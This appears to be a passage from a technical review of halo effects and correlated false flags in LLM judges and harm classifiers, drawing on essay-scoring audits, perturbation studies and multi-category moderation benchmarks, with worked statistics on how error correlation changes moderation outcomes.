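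Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine LLMs flagged more readily than the median human rater, then tested whether each model's severity varied by item. The models were especially ready to give the overall hate speech label, and generally more reluctant on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. This is direct evidence that these models over-flag harms unequally across items. However, the study did not report residual correlations, and each estimate averages over comments, so the results can't show whether a model's excess ratings fall on the same comments.

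The method's main difficulty is deciding where θ should come from. If θ is estimated only from one classifier's flags, it includes any halo in them, so subtracting θ removes the halo too. As with subtracting a human rater's overall score, the residuals then tend to correlate negatively even when nothing is wrong. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, cites a result by Yen that the expected residual correlation for *n* independent items is about −1/(*n* − 1). This gives −.25 for five categories and −.08 for fourteen, so with few categories an average residual correlation of zero may be a sign of dependence.

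Questionnaire designers have a rule of thumb for spotting dependent items, but it is poorly suited to detecting halo. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* reports simulations by Christensen and colleagues in which no single cut-off worked everywhere, though a residual correlation 0.2 above the average was a reasonably stable sign of dependence. This rule can identify two questions that ask nearly the same thing. However, a general impression could raise the correlation between every pair by the same amount, so no pair would stand out from the average. A safer baseline is the average residual correlation that the same analysis gives on flags simulated from the fitted model, which contains no halo.

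Estimating θ from many other raters avoids most of the self-cancelling problem, but the result then depends on who those raters are. In Sunkavalli's study, the same trained humans had residual correlations of .00 to .26 when the model was fitted to humans alone and .36 to .59 when it also included LLM judges. This is probably because the judges outnumbered the humans and largely determined θ, so wherever the humans as a group rated an essay differently from the judges, their residuals moved together. θ also absorbs any halo that all the raters share, so the residual correlations don't show it.

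The model also assumes that one scale is enough. This is defensible for Sachdeva and Boudol's instrument, whose designers chose items ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide. But a moderation list that contains hate, self-harm and sexual content has no such order. A text can be extreme on one and harmless on the others, so forcing all three onto a single scale will leave positive residual correlations between related harms and negative ones between unrelated harms, even without a halo effect.

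Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) caution in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that a large residual may also reflect disagreement between raters, a poor fit or some structure that the model leaves out. They fitted the model separately to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The human and LLM estimates of overall quality correlated at .37, but the typical size of the residuals on the same summary and criterion correlated at only .15. If harm ratings behave similarly, residuals from human raters would be a poor baseline for an LLM.

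If a developer has good gold labels for every category, the false flag rates on harassing and clean posts are easier to interpret than the analyses above. The Rasch model is more useful when many raters have scored the same texts and differ widely in how readily they flag.

### What correlation does to the number of flags

Correlated errors matter most to a platform that acts on the number of flags. Suppose a classifier has *L* categories, each with the same false positive rate *p* on clean texts, and every pair of false flags has the same correlation *r*. The average number of false flags per text is *Lp*, whatever the correlation. The variance is the sum of the *L* separate variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), plus a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *L*(*L* − 1) ordered pairs of categories, which comes to

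*Lp*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*L* − 1)*r*)

Results from Zhu's ten-point checklist roughly match this formula. With an error correlation of .063, the formula's last factor is 1.57, and the observed variance was about 1.53 times what independent errors would give.

The next table applies the formula to ten categories with a false positive rate of 5% each. Its last two columns give the share of clean texts that would trigger each of two simple moderation rules. The variance alone doesn't determine these shares, so the middle row also assumes that each text has a single false-flag probability for all ten categories, drawn from a beta distribution.

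| Correlation between false flags | Average false flags per text | Variance | Texts with any flag | Texts with three or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.76 | 20% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5% | 5% |

If a platform sends every flagged text to human review, correlated errors reduce the workload. Reviewers would receive 40% of clean texts if errors were independent, but 5% if they were perfectly correlated. Correlation has the opposite effect if the platform removes only texts with three or more flags. This rule would wrongly remove 1.2% of clean texts if errors were independent, because three mistakes on one text would be rare, but 5% if they were perfectly correlated. The error rate is even higher at a moderate correlation of 0.3, where more texts collect three or four false flags and fewer collect all ten.

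The same problem affects anyone who treats several flags as separate pieces of evidence. If each of three categories falsely flags 1 in 20 clean texts, the chance that all three falsely flag the same clean text is 1 in 8,000 when their errors are independent, but 1 in 20 when their errors are perfectly correlated. Multiplying the published false positive rates assumes independence, so a developer who sets a three-flag rule this way would expect far fewer mistaken removals than the platform will get.

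### Base rates, gold labels and reliability scores

The maximum value of phi depends on how common each flag is. *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables* (Olivier and Bell, 2013) shows that two yes-or-no variables can reach a correlation of 1 only if they are equally common. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of posts for hate and 20% for harassment, and every post flagged for hate is also flagged for harassment. Phi is then only .20, even though the overlap is as large as it can be. A chart of phi for every pair of categories can therefore make a rare harm look nearly independent of a common one, even when every post flagged for the rare harm is also flagged for the common one.

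Dividing phi by its maximum is a partial remedy, though Olivier and Bell repeat a warning about using it when the two rates are far apart. They prefer the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling. Among the 800 clean posts, the odds of a false violence flag are 72 times as high when there is also a false harassment flag as when there isn't. But odds ratios can be unstable when flags are rare. In the hate and harassment case the ratio would be infinite, because no post has a hate flag alone, and in a small sample one more post could make it modest. The raw counts belong beside either statistic. When a classifier returns scores, an analyst can also correlate those within each gold-label group, so that the result doesn't depend on the developer's thresholds.

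Gold labels can mislead because annotators who score every category in one sitting may show halo themselves, as human raters of essays and reviews do. Their labels would then overstate how often harms really occur together, and a classifier that copied their halo would appear to make no errors. This is a practical concern because Sunkavalli found a residual correlation of .48 in the pooled human scores used as the reference for one set of essays.

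Gold labels that record only the most prominent harm cause the opposite problem, because they make correct second flags look like halo. Suppose reviewers re-examine the 100 posts labeled only as harassment and find that 25 contain real threats, all of which the classifier had flagged for violence. The classifier also flagged 15 of the other 75 for violence. The false flag rate therefore falls from 40% to 20%, and its excess over the 7.5% rate for clean posts falls from 32.5 percentage points to 12.5.

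Reliability coefficients can also mislead, because they need no gold labels and appear to measure the judge. One of them, the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), is high when a set of yes-or-no items tends to rank the same responses high and low. On the 180 science answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable decisions, Zhu obtained a KR-20 of .5223 from the judge's decisions and .5231 from the correct ones. The low value therefore isn't evidence that the judge performed poorly, since a judge that made no errors would have scored almost the same.

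The coefficient depends heavily on the sample. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had a KR-20 anywhere from .01 to .68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A test set that mixed blatant abuse with holiday greetings would probably give a harm classifier a much higher coefficient than a set of borderline posts. Researchers have already treated such coefficients as properties of the judge. Zhu cites work by Choi and colleagues that treats a related reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge.

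Halo can raise the coefficient, which makes it even harder to interpret. When Zhu added errors independently to the correct decisions at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 averaged .470. The judge's real errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised it to .522. For the two categories in the invented test, the standardised version of the coefficient is about .75 for the classifier's flags and .40 for the gold labels, so the classifier with the halo looks more reliable than the labels it fails to match. Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient alongside its value on the gold labels and the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each item.

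## Do LLM judges show halo, and more of it than people?

One quality of a text affects the scores LLM judges give its other qualities. We don't yet know whether this happens more with LLM judges than with people, because the result of the most careful comparison so far reversed after a check. All of this evidence comes from judges that grade essays, summaries and chatbot answers, so it applies to harm classifiers only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since scoring an essay on five traits in one call is much like scoring a post for five harms.

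### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit evaluates LLM judges as exam markers. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose official rubric scores five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The other 1,400 were student essays in English. Each model scored each essay three times, except for one model that didn't score the English essays because its provider had restricted access to it. For the Portuguese essays, each model returned all five scores in a single call.

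Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the main data, though the record is in the author's own version control, so outsiders can't confirm the date. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average residual correlation between competencies from a many-facet Rasch model. The mean across the twelve judges was .264, with a range from .15 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

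A judge's agreement with human markers did not predict its halo. For all twelve judges, the correlation between their total scores and the human totals was between .47 and .56. Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite had almost the same correlation with the human totals, at .51 and .50, but Nova 2 Lite's residual correlation was three times as high. Newer versions did not consistently show less halo. The residual correlation fell from .38 to .16 between Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but rose from .25 to .49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. A developer therefore can't assume that a new version will show the same halo as the previous one.

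The panel included no models from OpenAI or Google. The judges also had only 100 tokens per answer, roughly 75 words, which left little room to reason before scoring. Judges that reason first may behave differently.

### The comparison with people, and its reversal

The human baseline came from sets 7 and 8 of the English essays, which two trained raters had scored trait by trait. The raters' residual correlations were .00 to .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, and Sunkavalli used a pooled figure of .148. Sunkavalli planned to conclude that judges showed more halo than people if the judges' figure was more than .10 higher, and it was .116 higher.

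This narrow pass depended on pooling two very different sets. On set 8 alone, the human figure was about the same as the judges' mean. It was also unclear from the plan whether the judges had to pass on average or individually, and only five of the twelve passed individually. More seriously, the judges marked Portuguese essays on exam competencies, while the humans marked English essays on other traits. The Rasch model may have removed more of the true correlation from one set of scores than from the other.

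Sunkavalli therefore had eleven of the judges score sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the human raters and put judges and humans into one model for each set, which reversed the result.

| Comparison | Residual correlation, LLM judges | Residual correlation, trained humans |
|---|---|---|
| Original: judges on Portuguese essays, humans on English ones | .15 to .49, mean .264 | .00 to .07 on set 7, .26 on set 8 |
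| Same essays and traits, set 7 | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

On set 7, no judge showed more halo than either human rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B showed more halo than one rater but less than the other, and no judge showed more than both.

Sunkavalli considers the same-essay check the better estimate but calls the question unresolved until someone repeats the check with a plan registered in advance. One reason is that the check was run after the original result was known and after an independent review had criticised the mismatch between the essays. It might never have been run if the original comparison had found no excess halo in the judges. The other reason is that the statistic depends heavily on which raters are in the model, as the jump in the human figures between the two comparisons shows.

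A simplified calculation shows how the number of raters could have pushed the two comparisons in opposite directions. Suppose the model estimates an essay's quality by averaging its raters' scores, and each rater has an independent overall impression of the essay. Subtracting that average to get the residuals removes half the variance of these impressions if there are two raters, but only one-twelfth if there are twelve. The original comparison would then have hidden much more of the humans' halo than of the judges'.

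The same-essay check subtracted the average across eleven judges and two humans. If the judges share an impression of an essay, perhaps because they all like long ones, this leaves only 2/13 of that impression in each judge's residuals. It also adds 11/13 of the impression, with the sign reversed, to each human's residuals on every trait, so even a human with no halo would appear to have some. The check may therefore have been as unfair to the humans as the original comparison was to the judges. A fairer check would estimate the essays' quality from a separate panel of raters.

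### Experts and crowdworkers

The answer also depends on which people the judges are compared with. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares how two recent open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored summaries on four criteria with how experts and crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four criteria. The models distinguished between the criteria about as sharply as the experts did.

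The measure behind this result was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. Averaged over pairs of criteria, it was .10 for Gemma 3 and .06 for Qwen 3.5. These low values are weaker evidence against halo than they look, because alpha also falls when a judge uses different parts of the scale for different criteria. If a judge gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3 for relevance and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency, alpha is about zero even though the scores are perfectly correlated. If the models routinely scored fluency higher than relevance, a strong halo effect could go undetected.

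Noise alone doesn't explain the gap between expert and crowdworker raters. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with both groups on the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at .43 to .61 with three experts' scores, but at only .03 to .07 with five crowdworkers' scores. Both groups' average scores were reliable, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a judge separates criteria better than people do, or only as well, depending on which kind of rater they hired.

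### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

A rater with halo might still notice that an essay's logic is weaker than its vocabulary. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) tested this ability in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, using 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty trained raters had scored each essay overall and on ten aspects, such as complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. The reference scores came from the twelve raters who scored consistently on every aspect. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored the essays with a separate prompt for each aspect.

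Ordinary agreement figures were a poor measure of whether a model could tell the aspects apart. GPT-4.1 matched the reference scores for complexity better when the prompt asked for an overall score (a correlation of .927) than when it asked about complexity (.848). The gap was much wider for willingness to communicate, at .910 and .340. Llama showed the opposite pattern for complexity, with a correlation of .814 when asked about complexity and .758 when asked for an overall score.

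An overall score could do so well because the human reference scores for the three aspects that Bannò and colleagues report in detail correlated at .976 to .993 with the human overall score. They attribute such correlations partly to real links between skills and partly to halo. The human raters had given their overall score first, which the general impression model implies would increase halo. The reference scores may therefore contain halo that the twelve raters shared, so GPT-4.1's .340 for willingness to communicate doesn't prove that it judged this aspect badly.

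Bannò and colleagues proposed comparing each aspect's score with the essay's own average. They put all aspects on a common scale and counted an aspect as a relative strength or weakness if it differed from that average by at least one standard deviation. The next table shows how well each rater identified these strengths and weaknesses, measured by F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. Random guessing would score about 12 out of 100.

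| Rater | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| One trained human | 31.4 | 34.6 |

The paper concludes that LLMs tend to beat a single human at finding weaknesses, but on average only GPT-4.1 did. The differences are small, and the human had an advantage, having contributed to the reference scores. The average of just two human raters beat all three models.

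A judge whose aspect scores reflected only a general impression would perform near chance, so these models pick up something specific about each aspect. But subtracting the essay's own average also removes any impression that raises all ten scores equally, so the method can't measure how large the halo is.

### Criteria that collapse into one

Some of the strongest claims about halo in LLM judges rest on raw correlations that don't control for real differences in quality. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They had four judges rate the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and give an overall verdict, all in one pass. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above .93,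 even though the judges had been told not to mix criteria.

Halo is only one possible explanation. The models under test ranged from opt-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. If a model can barely write a coherent paragraph, low marks for correctness, completeness and style are all accurate. The prompt also linked correctness to conciseness by including a statement that short answers usually score higher on each.

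Missing data may also have contributed. When the software couldn't find a verdict in a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened to about 13% of the scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B, at almost the same rate for every criterion. If one failure usually affected all five verdicts, those scores would match even without a halo effect.

Another of the paper's results fits poorly with a single general impression. If one impression determined every score, the five specific scores should predict the overall verdict almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found that the specific scores left 26% of the verdict's variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it did not reason first. This result would be compatible with the correlations if those were between models' average scores, since averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the noise in single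 verdicts. But the .93 correlation would then be weak evidence about whether a judge's errors coincide on the same answer.

Feuer and colleagues also had judges score some criteria in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models hardly did. They concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found. This is weak evidence about halo, because the ranking can stay the same while the correlations between criteria within single answers change considerably.

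Criteria also correlate highly when people do the scoring. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), former management consultants scored 210 responses from three AI research agents on five criteria. One consultant scored each response and another checked the scores. The criteria correlated at about .60 on average, even though an expert had revised the rubric to remove overlaps. The correlations ranged from .45, between data integrity and format, to .74, between data integrity and the accuracy of calculations and other operations.

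Some of that correlation probably comes from responses that deserved low scores on every criterion. OpenAI's agent received 35 zeros, and the paper's counts imply that they all came from seven responses that scored zero throughout. The paper also lists seven technical failures for this agent, probably the same seven responses. An agent that crashes before finishing its report may well deserve zero for everything. The .60 therefore doesn't measure the consultants' halo, and it isn't a baseline that an LLM judge should match.

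An earlier study of Arena-Hard Auto, *Style Outweighs Substance* by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), compared the same five criteria with the overall score, using four judges of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, a model's style score correlated with its overall score at .999, its completeness score at .963 and its correctness score at .881. The researchers concluded that judges give style too much weight, but a favorable overall judgment may instead raise the style score. Conciseness correlated with the overall score at only .114, so these judges were not simply giving the same score on all five criteria.

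Feuer and colleagues then altered the best model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making the tone sarcastic cut the overall score by 96%, while changing one important fact cut it by only 13%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the factual error did not. The results do show what judges of that period penalized, but they can't show halo between criteria, which would require checking whether sarcasm also lowered the correctness score.

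### Damaging one quality at a time

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) damaged 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables in 18 ways each, such as adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. LLM judges scored the original and damaged versions on eleven criteria. Forty human annotators judged which criteria the damage should affect, and with detailed definitions their answers matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

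The next table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on a five-point scale.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Coherence | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.91 | 2.54 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the judge's non-contradiction scores by more than a point, although they should not have affected them. Conflicting facts lowered unrelated scores even more. A summary that names the wrong brand of tablet can be perfectly grammatical, but errors of this kind lowered grammaticality scores by almost three points. Putting sentences in the wrong order should have lowered coherence scores but barely did.

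This pattern partly fits two of the explanations for human halo. Conflicting facts lowered every score by a similar amount, as a general impression would. But only some kinds of damage spread across scores, which suggests that grammar and contradiction were salient dimensions for the judge. Hu and colleagues found the same sensitivity even when they left the criterion blank. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. The judge scored one criterion per prompt, so it can't have anchored on scores it had already written.

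GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged. Both models are long out of date, but later, less detailed work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a "criteria entanglement bias", in which judges give similar scores on several dimensions even when a text is objectively weaker on some. Some researchers now score criteria separately as a precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so by default, citing Hu and colleagues and Feuer and colleagues' 2025 paper among its reasons. Sunkavalli found that separate calls roughly halved the residual correlation.

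*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the meaning of each criterion but kept the text the same, using 1,000 health conversations with answers by Gemma and LLaMA models. A judge that follows the criterion should reverse its verdict, but this happened for only 16.8% of the pairs of original and reversed criteria with Gemma and 32.2% of those with LLaMA. The judge may have been marking its impression of the answer, or it may have misread the reversed wording. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some were probably faulty despite a manual check, but faulty wording is unlikely to explain so many failures.

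*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) found a halo effect outside text grading. It tested 20 models on pairs of management decisions that differed only in the detail meant to trigger a bias. The usual score was the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so ratings of 6 and 4 would give .33. Halo averaged .34, the sixth highest of the 30 biases tested. It ranged from .14 to .53 across models, while random answers scored about zero. No people took the same test, so it doesn't show whether the models were more biased than managers would be.

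### What each design can show

The correlation between two scores depends on how much the texts vary, as well as on the size of the spillover measured in a perturbation experiment. In Hu and colleagues' results, spelling mistakes lowered non-contradiction scores about a third as much as grammaticality scores. Suppose that ratio also holds for small errors, and that the texts' actual grammar and contradictions are unrelated. If both vary equally in a batch of texts, the spillover alone makes the two scores correlate at about .32. If the texts are well edited, so that grammar varies only a fifth as much, the correlation is about .07, even though the judge is equally prone to halo.

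Perturbation experiments are the best evidence that an LLM judge's assessment of one quality changes its score for another, but they don't show how much this matters on ordinary texts. Raw correlations between scores describe ordinary texts, but they reflect real links between qualities and the range of quality in the sample as well as halo. Removing an estimate of overall quality, as Sunkavalli did, solves part of that problem. Comparing judges with people also requires both to score the same texts on the same criteria, and even then the choice of model can reverse which shows more halo.

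Researchers could ask trained people and LLM judges to score the same original and damaged texts, without telling them which are which, and compare how far each group's scores fall on the undamaged qualities. Each original would be the baseline for its damaged version, so researchers would not need a panel of raters to estimate quality. Hu and colleagues had most of the materials for this experiment, but they used their human annotators to decide which scores should fall and did not measure the annotators' own halo.

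## What do tests of harm classifiers show?

Tests of harm classifiers show that some LLMs over-flag heavily and others hardly at all, but not whether false flags for different harms fall on the same texts. Sunkavalli measured that kind of correlation in LLM essay judges, but a search of recent preprints found no study that reports it for harm categories. A few papers publish enough detail to set an upper limit on any halo effect in their data.

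### False alarms on a single flag

Most tests of over-flagging ask for one yes-or-no decision per text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing safety benchmarks into a set of about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmless, and asked models whether to flag each one. The next table compares six general-purpose LLMs with four guard models, which are trained specifically for moderation. It leaves out the benchmark on everyday moral judgments, which the guard models' policies don't cover.

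| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose LLMs, mean | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The general-purpose models vary widely. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Without Llama, the 32.9% average in the table would be about 23%. The guards flag few harmless texts, but they also miss harmful ones. ShieldGemma's policy covers four kinds of harm, so it passes many texts that the benchmarks count as harmful for other reasons.

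Some of the over-flagging came from the letters the models used to answer, "A" to flag a text and "B" to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-alarm rate on one set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts fell from 97% to 33%. The general-purpose models in the table are also fairly small and old. A newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% of the harmless texts across the seven benchmarks.

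Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a more specific cause of false flags in a recent model. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million comments from news sites and used the majority vote of crowd workers as the gold label. Haiku flagged 22% of the comments as toxic, and the crowd flagged 7.6%. Even if Haiku caught every comment the crowd labelled toxic, it wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest.

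These false flags were concentrated on comments that address somebody. Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven LLMs in the study had this bias. It remained when Yue and Vance allowed each model only as many flags as the crowd had given, so a developer could not have detected it from the total number of flags alone. Under that limit, on a 5% sample of the articles, the models wrongly flagged comments with at least four second-person words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as comments with none.

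The study used a single toxicity label, so it doesn't measure correlation between categories. Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" when asked about abuse on Reddit, hate speech on Gab and personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages, though not when it judged chatbot dialogues. If one classifier checked the same comments for all three harms, its false flags would probably be correlated, because "you" would make each of them more likely.

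A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose a fifth of clean comments contain "you" at least four times and the rest don't contain it at all. Suppose also that, in each of two categories, a classifier has Haiku's false positive rates of 51% for the first group and 12% for the second, and that its errors are otherwise independent. The false flags for the two categories would then have a phi of about .15. This correlated over-flagging would come from one misleading word and wouldn't require the model to form a general impression of the comment.

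LLM classifiers don't always over-flag. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), human annotators marked 46 of 500 Bengali social media posts as hateful, while ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude each marked between 9 and 26. Claude also labeled 231 of the posts as negative in sentiment, compared with the humans' 90, yet it marked only 26 as hateful. Its tendency to label posts negative did not lead it to over-flag hate. This is only mild evidence against halo, because sentiment is not a harm category and a complaint about the weather can be negative without being offensive.

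Measured rates of over-flagging also depend on the gold labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a manual check of one guard model's errors on five benchmarks. A notable share of the false positives were texts that arguably deserved to be flagged.

### False flags in four categories

The closest published evidence on false flags in several categories comes from a Microsoft study, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026). Trained annotators labeled 1,250 prompts, and a chatbot's response to each, for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. GPT-5 then scored the same texts from 0 to 7 in every category, and scores of 2 or more counted as harmful. The next table shows the results for the responses, including flag totals and false positive rates calculated from the paper's counts.

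| Category | Responses harmful according to annotators | GPT-5 flags | False flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 37 | 67 | 49 | 4.0% |
| Self-harm | 18 | 50 | 43 | 3.5% |
| Sexual | 58 | 47 | 23 | 1.9% |
| Violence | 33 | 139 | 118 | 9.7% |

GPT-5 raised four times as many violence flags as the annotators did, but too few flags for sexual content. Of its flags on prompts, 82% were correct, compared with only 23% of its flags on responses, even though its false positive rate was nearly the same on both (about 4% for prompts and 5% for responses). Much of the difference comes from the base rate, since the annotators found harm in 17% of their decisions about prompts and only 3% of those about responses.

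We can't tell from the counts how often two false flags fell on the same response. If the errors were independent, we would expect about 14 pairs of false flags to coincide. The actual number could be anywhere from zero to more than a hundred, since the 233 false flags could be spread over anywhere from 118 to 233 responses. At least 69 of the false violence flags must have come without a false hate flag, because false violence flags far outnumbered false hate flags.

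The prompts allow a better test because each harmful prompt had exactly one category in the gold labels. Annotators found at least one harm in 854 prompts and gave 854 harm labels. Any flag for another category on those prompts was therefore false. If a prompt's general nastiness strongly influenced GPT-5's flags, GPT-5 should have flagged many other categories too.

The paper's recall figures show how many false flags GPT-5 raised in each category, but not which prompts received them. Some may have been on the 396 harmless prompts. Assuming that all of them were on prompts with a different harm gives an upper limit on the false flag rate for those prompts.

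| Category | Prompts with a different harm | False flags on all prompts | Upper limit on the false flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 525 | about 45 | 9% |
| Self-harm | 748 | about 5 | 0.7% |
| Sexual | 665 | about 5 | 0.8% |
| Violence | 624 | about 117 | 19% |

The study's results are fairly strong evidence against a halo that spreads to every category. Of the 748 prompts that were hateful, sexual or violent but unrelated to self-harm, GPT-5 flagged at most about five for self-harm. The other model in the study, DeepSeek V3.1, had a similar pattern, with about 100 false flags each for hate and violence but only about 12 for sexual content.

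The upper limits for hate and violence do not rule out a narrower halo, mistakes about borderline violent wording, or missing gold labels. At least one prompt in a varied set of 854 probably contains a second harm. When Kou and colleagues had annotators relabel an older single-label set with every category that applied, the label counts changed most noticeably for hateful or violent content and for physical harm. Some of GPT-5's 117 violence flags counted as false may therefore be correct.

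The prompts were also easier to classify than most social media posts. Annotators wrote them to match the category definitions, and half were no longer than 21 tokens, or about 16 words. A general impression might affect the scores more when a post is longer and more ambiguous. A halo could also have raised scores without pushing them over the threshold, which would matter to a developer who uses the scores directly.

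Hu, Wei and Atluri also had two LLMs classify the cause of each error on the responses, with a third settling disagreements. The LLMs attributed 143 of the 233 false flags to words associated with harm in a safe text, such as the language of crisis support, and 89 to educational or similar framing. They attributed none to overlap between neighbouring categories. This suggests that specific words cause many false flags, but the list of possible causes didn't include a general impression of the text. The LLMs also considered each error separately, so the results can't show whether one word triggered several categories.

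Kou and colleagues collected gold labels for both prompts and LLM responses and used them to compare the accuracy of different detectors. Researchers could use the labels and the detectors' predictions to test directly how often each detector's false flags coincide.

### Getting every policy right

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) also gives scores on the strict measure that counts a text as correct only if every label is right. Each model received several policies in one prompt. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The model from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, gpt-oss-120b, scored 32.5%.

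Occasional, unrelated errors can produce scores this low, even if putting several policies in one prompt doesn't confuse the model. If a model is right about each of *L* policies with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability *a*ᴸ. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or the accuracy on each one, so the next table shows the accuracy per policy that would produce three of the scores for different numbers of policies.

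| Number of policies | gpt-oss-120b (32.5%) | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (46.3%) | Safety Reasoner (52.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69% | 77% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 | 95% | 96% | 97% |

With ten policies, the safeguard model could be right 93% of the time on each policy and still get all ten right for fewer than half the texts. The measure also magnifies differences between models, so the gap of almost 14 points between gpt-oss-120b and the safeguard model could come from a gap of about three points on each policy.

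For a given accuracy per policy, correlated errors raise this score, as they did in the invented test of 100 posts. A model that is 93% accurate on each of ten policies would get 93% of texts entirely right if its errors always fell on the same texts, but only 30% if no two errors ever fell on the same text. A score of 46.3% could therefore come from fairly accurate decisions with scattered errors or from less accurate decisions with clustered ones. Complete overlap is unlikely, since the safeguard model would then have been right about each policy only 46.3% of the time.

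A halo could still lower the score by creating extra errors. To detect it, OpenAI would have to report accuracy for each policy and separate false flags from misses, which the test counts equally against the model. The test also doesn't compare judging several policies together with judging one policy per call, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost by judging them together.

### Missing harms that occur together

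The main evidence against general over-flagging comes from a benchmark that tests whether classifiers find every harm in a text. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, gave more than 20 LLMs a list of twelve policies and asked them to name all the violations in each of 1,400 texts. The texts included 420 that were safe and 793 with at least two violations. The models tended to report common violations and leave out rarer ones, such as drug abuse or attacks on disabled people.

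The paper measures this with two versions of F1, a score that gives precision and recall equal weight. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all categories, so common categories affect it most. Macro-F1 is the average of the categories' separate F1 scores, so the drug category, with 34 texts, counts as much as insults, with 575. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 but a macro-F1 of 0.54.

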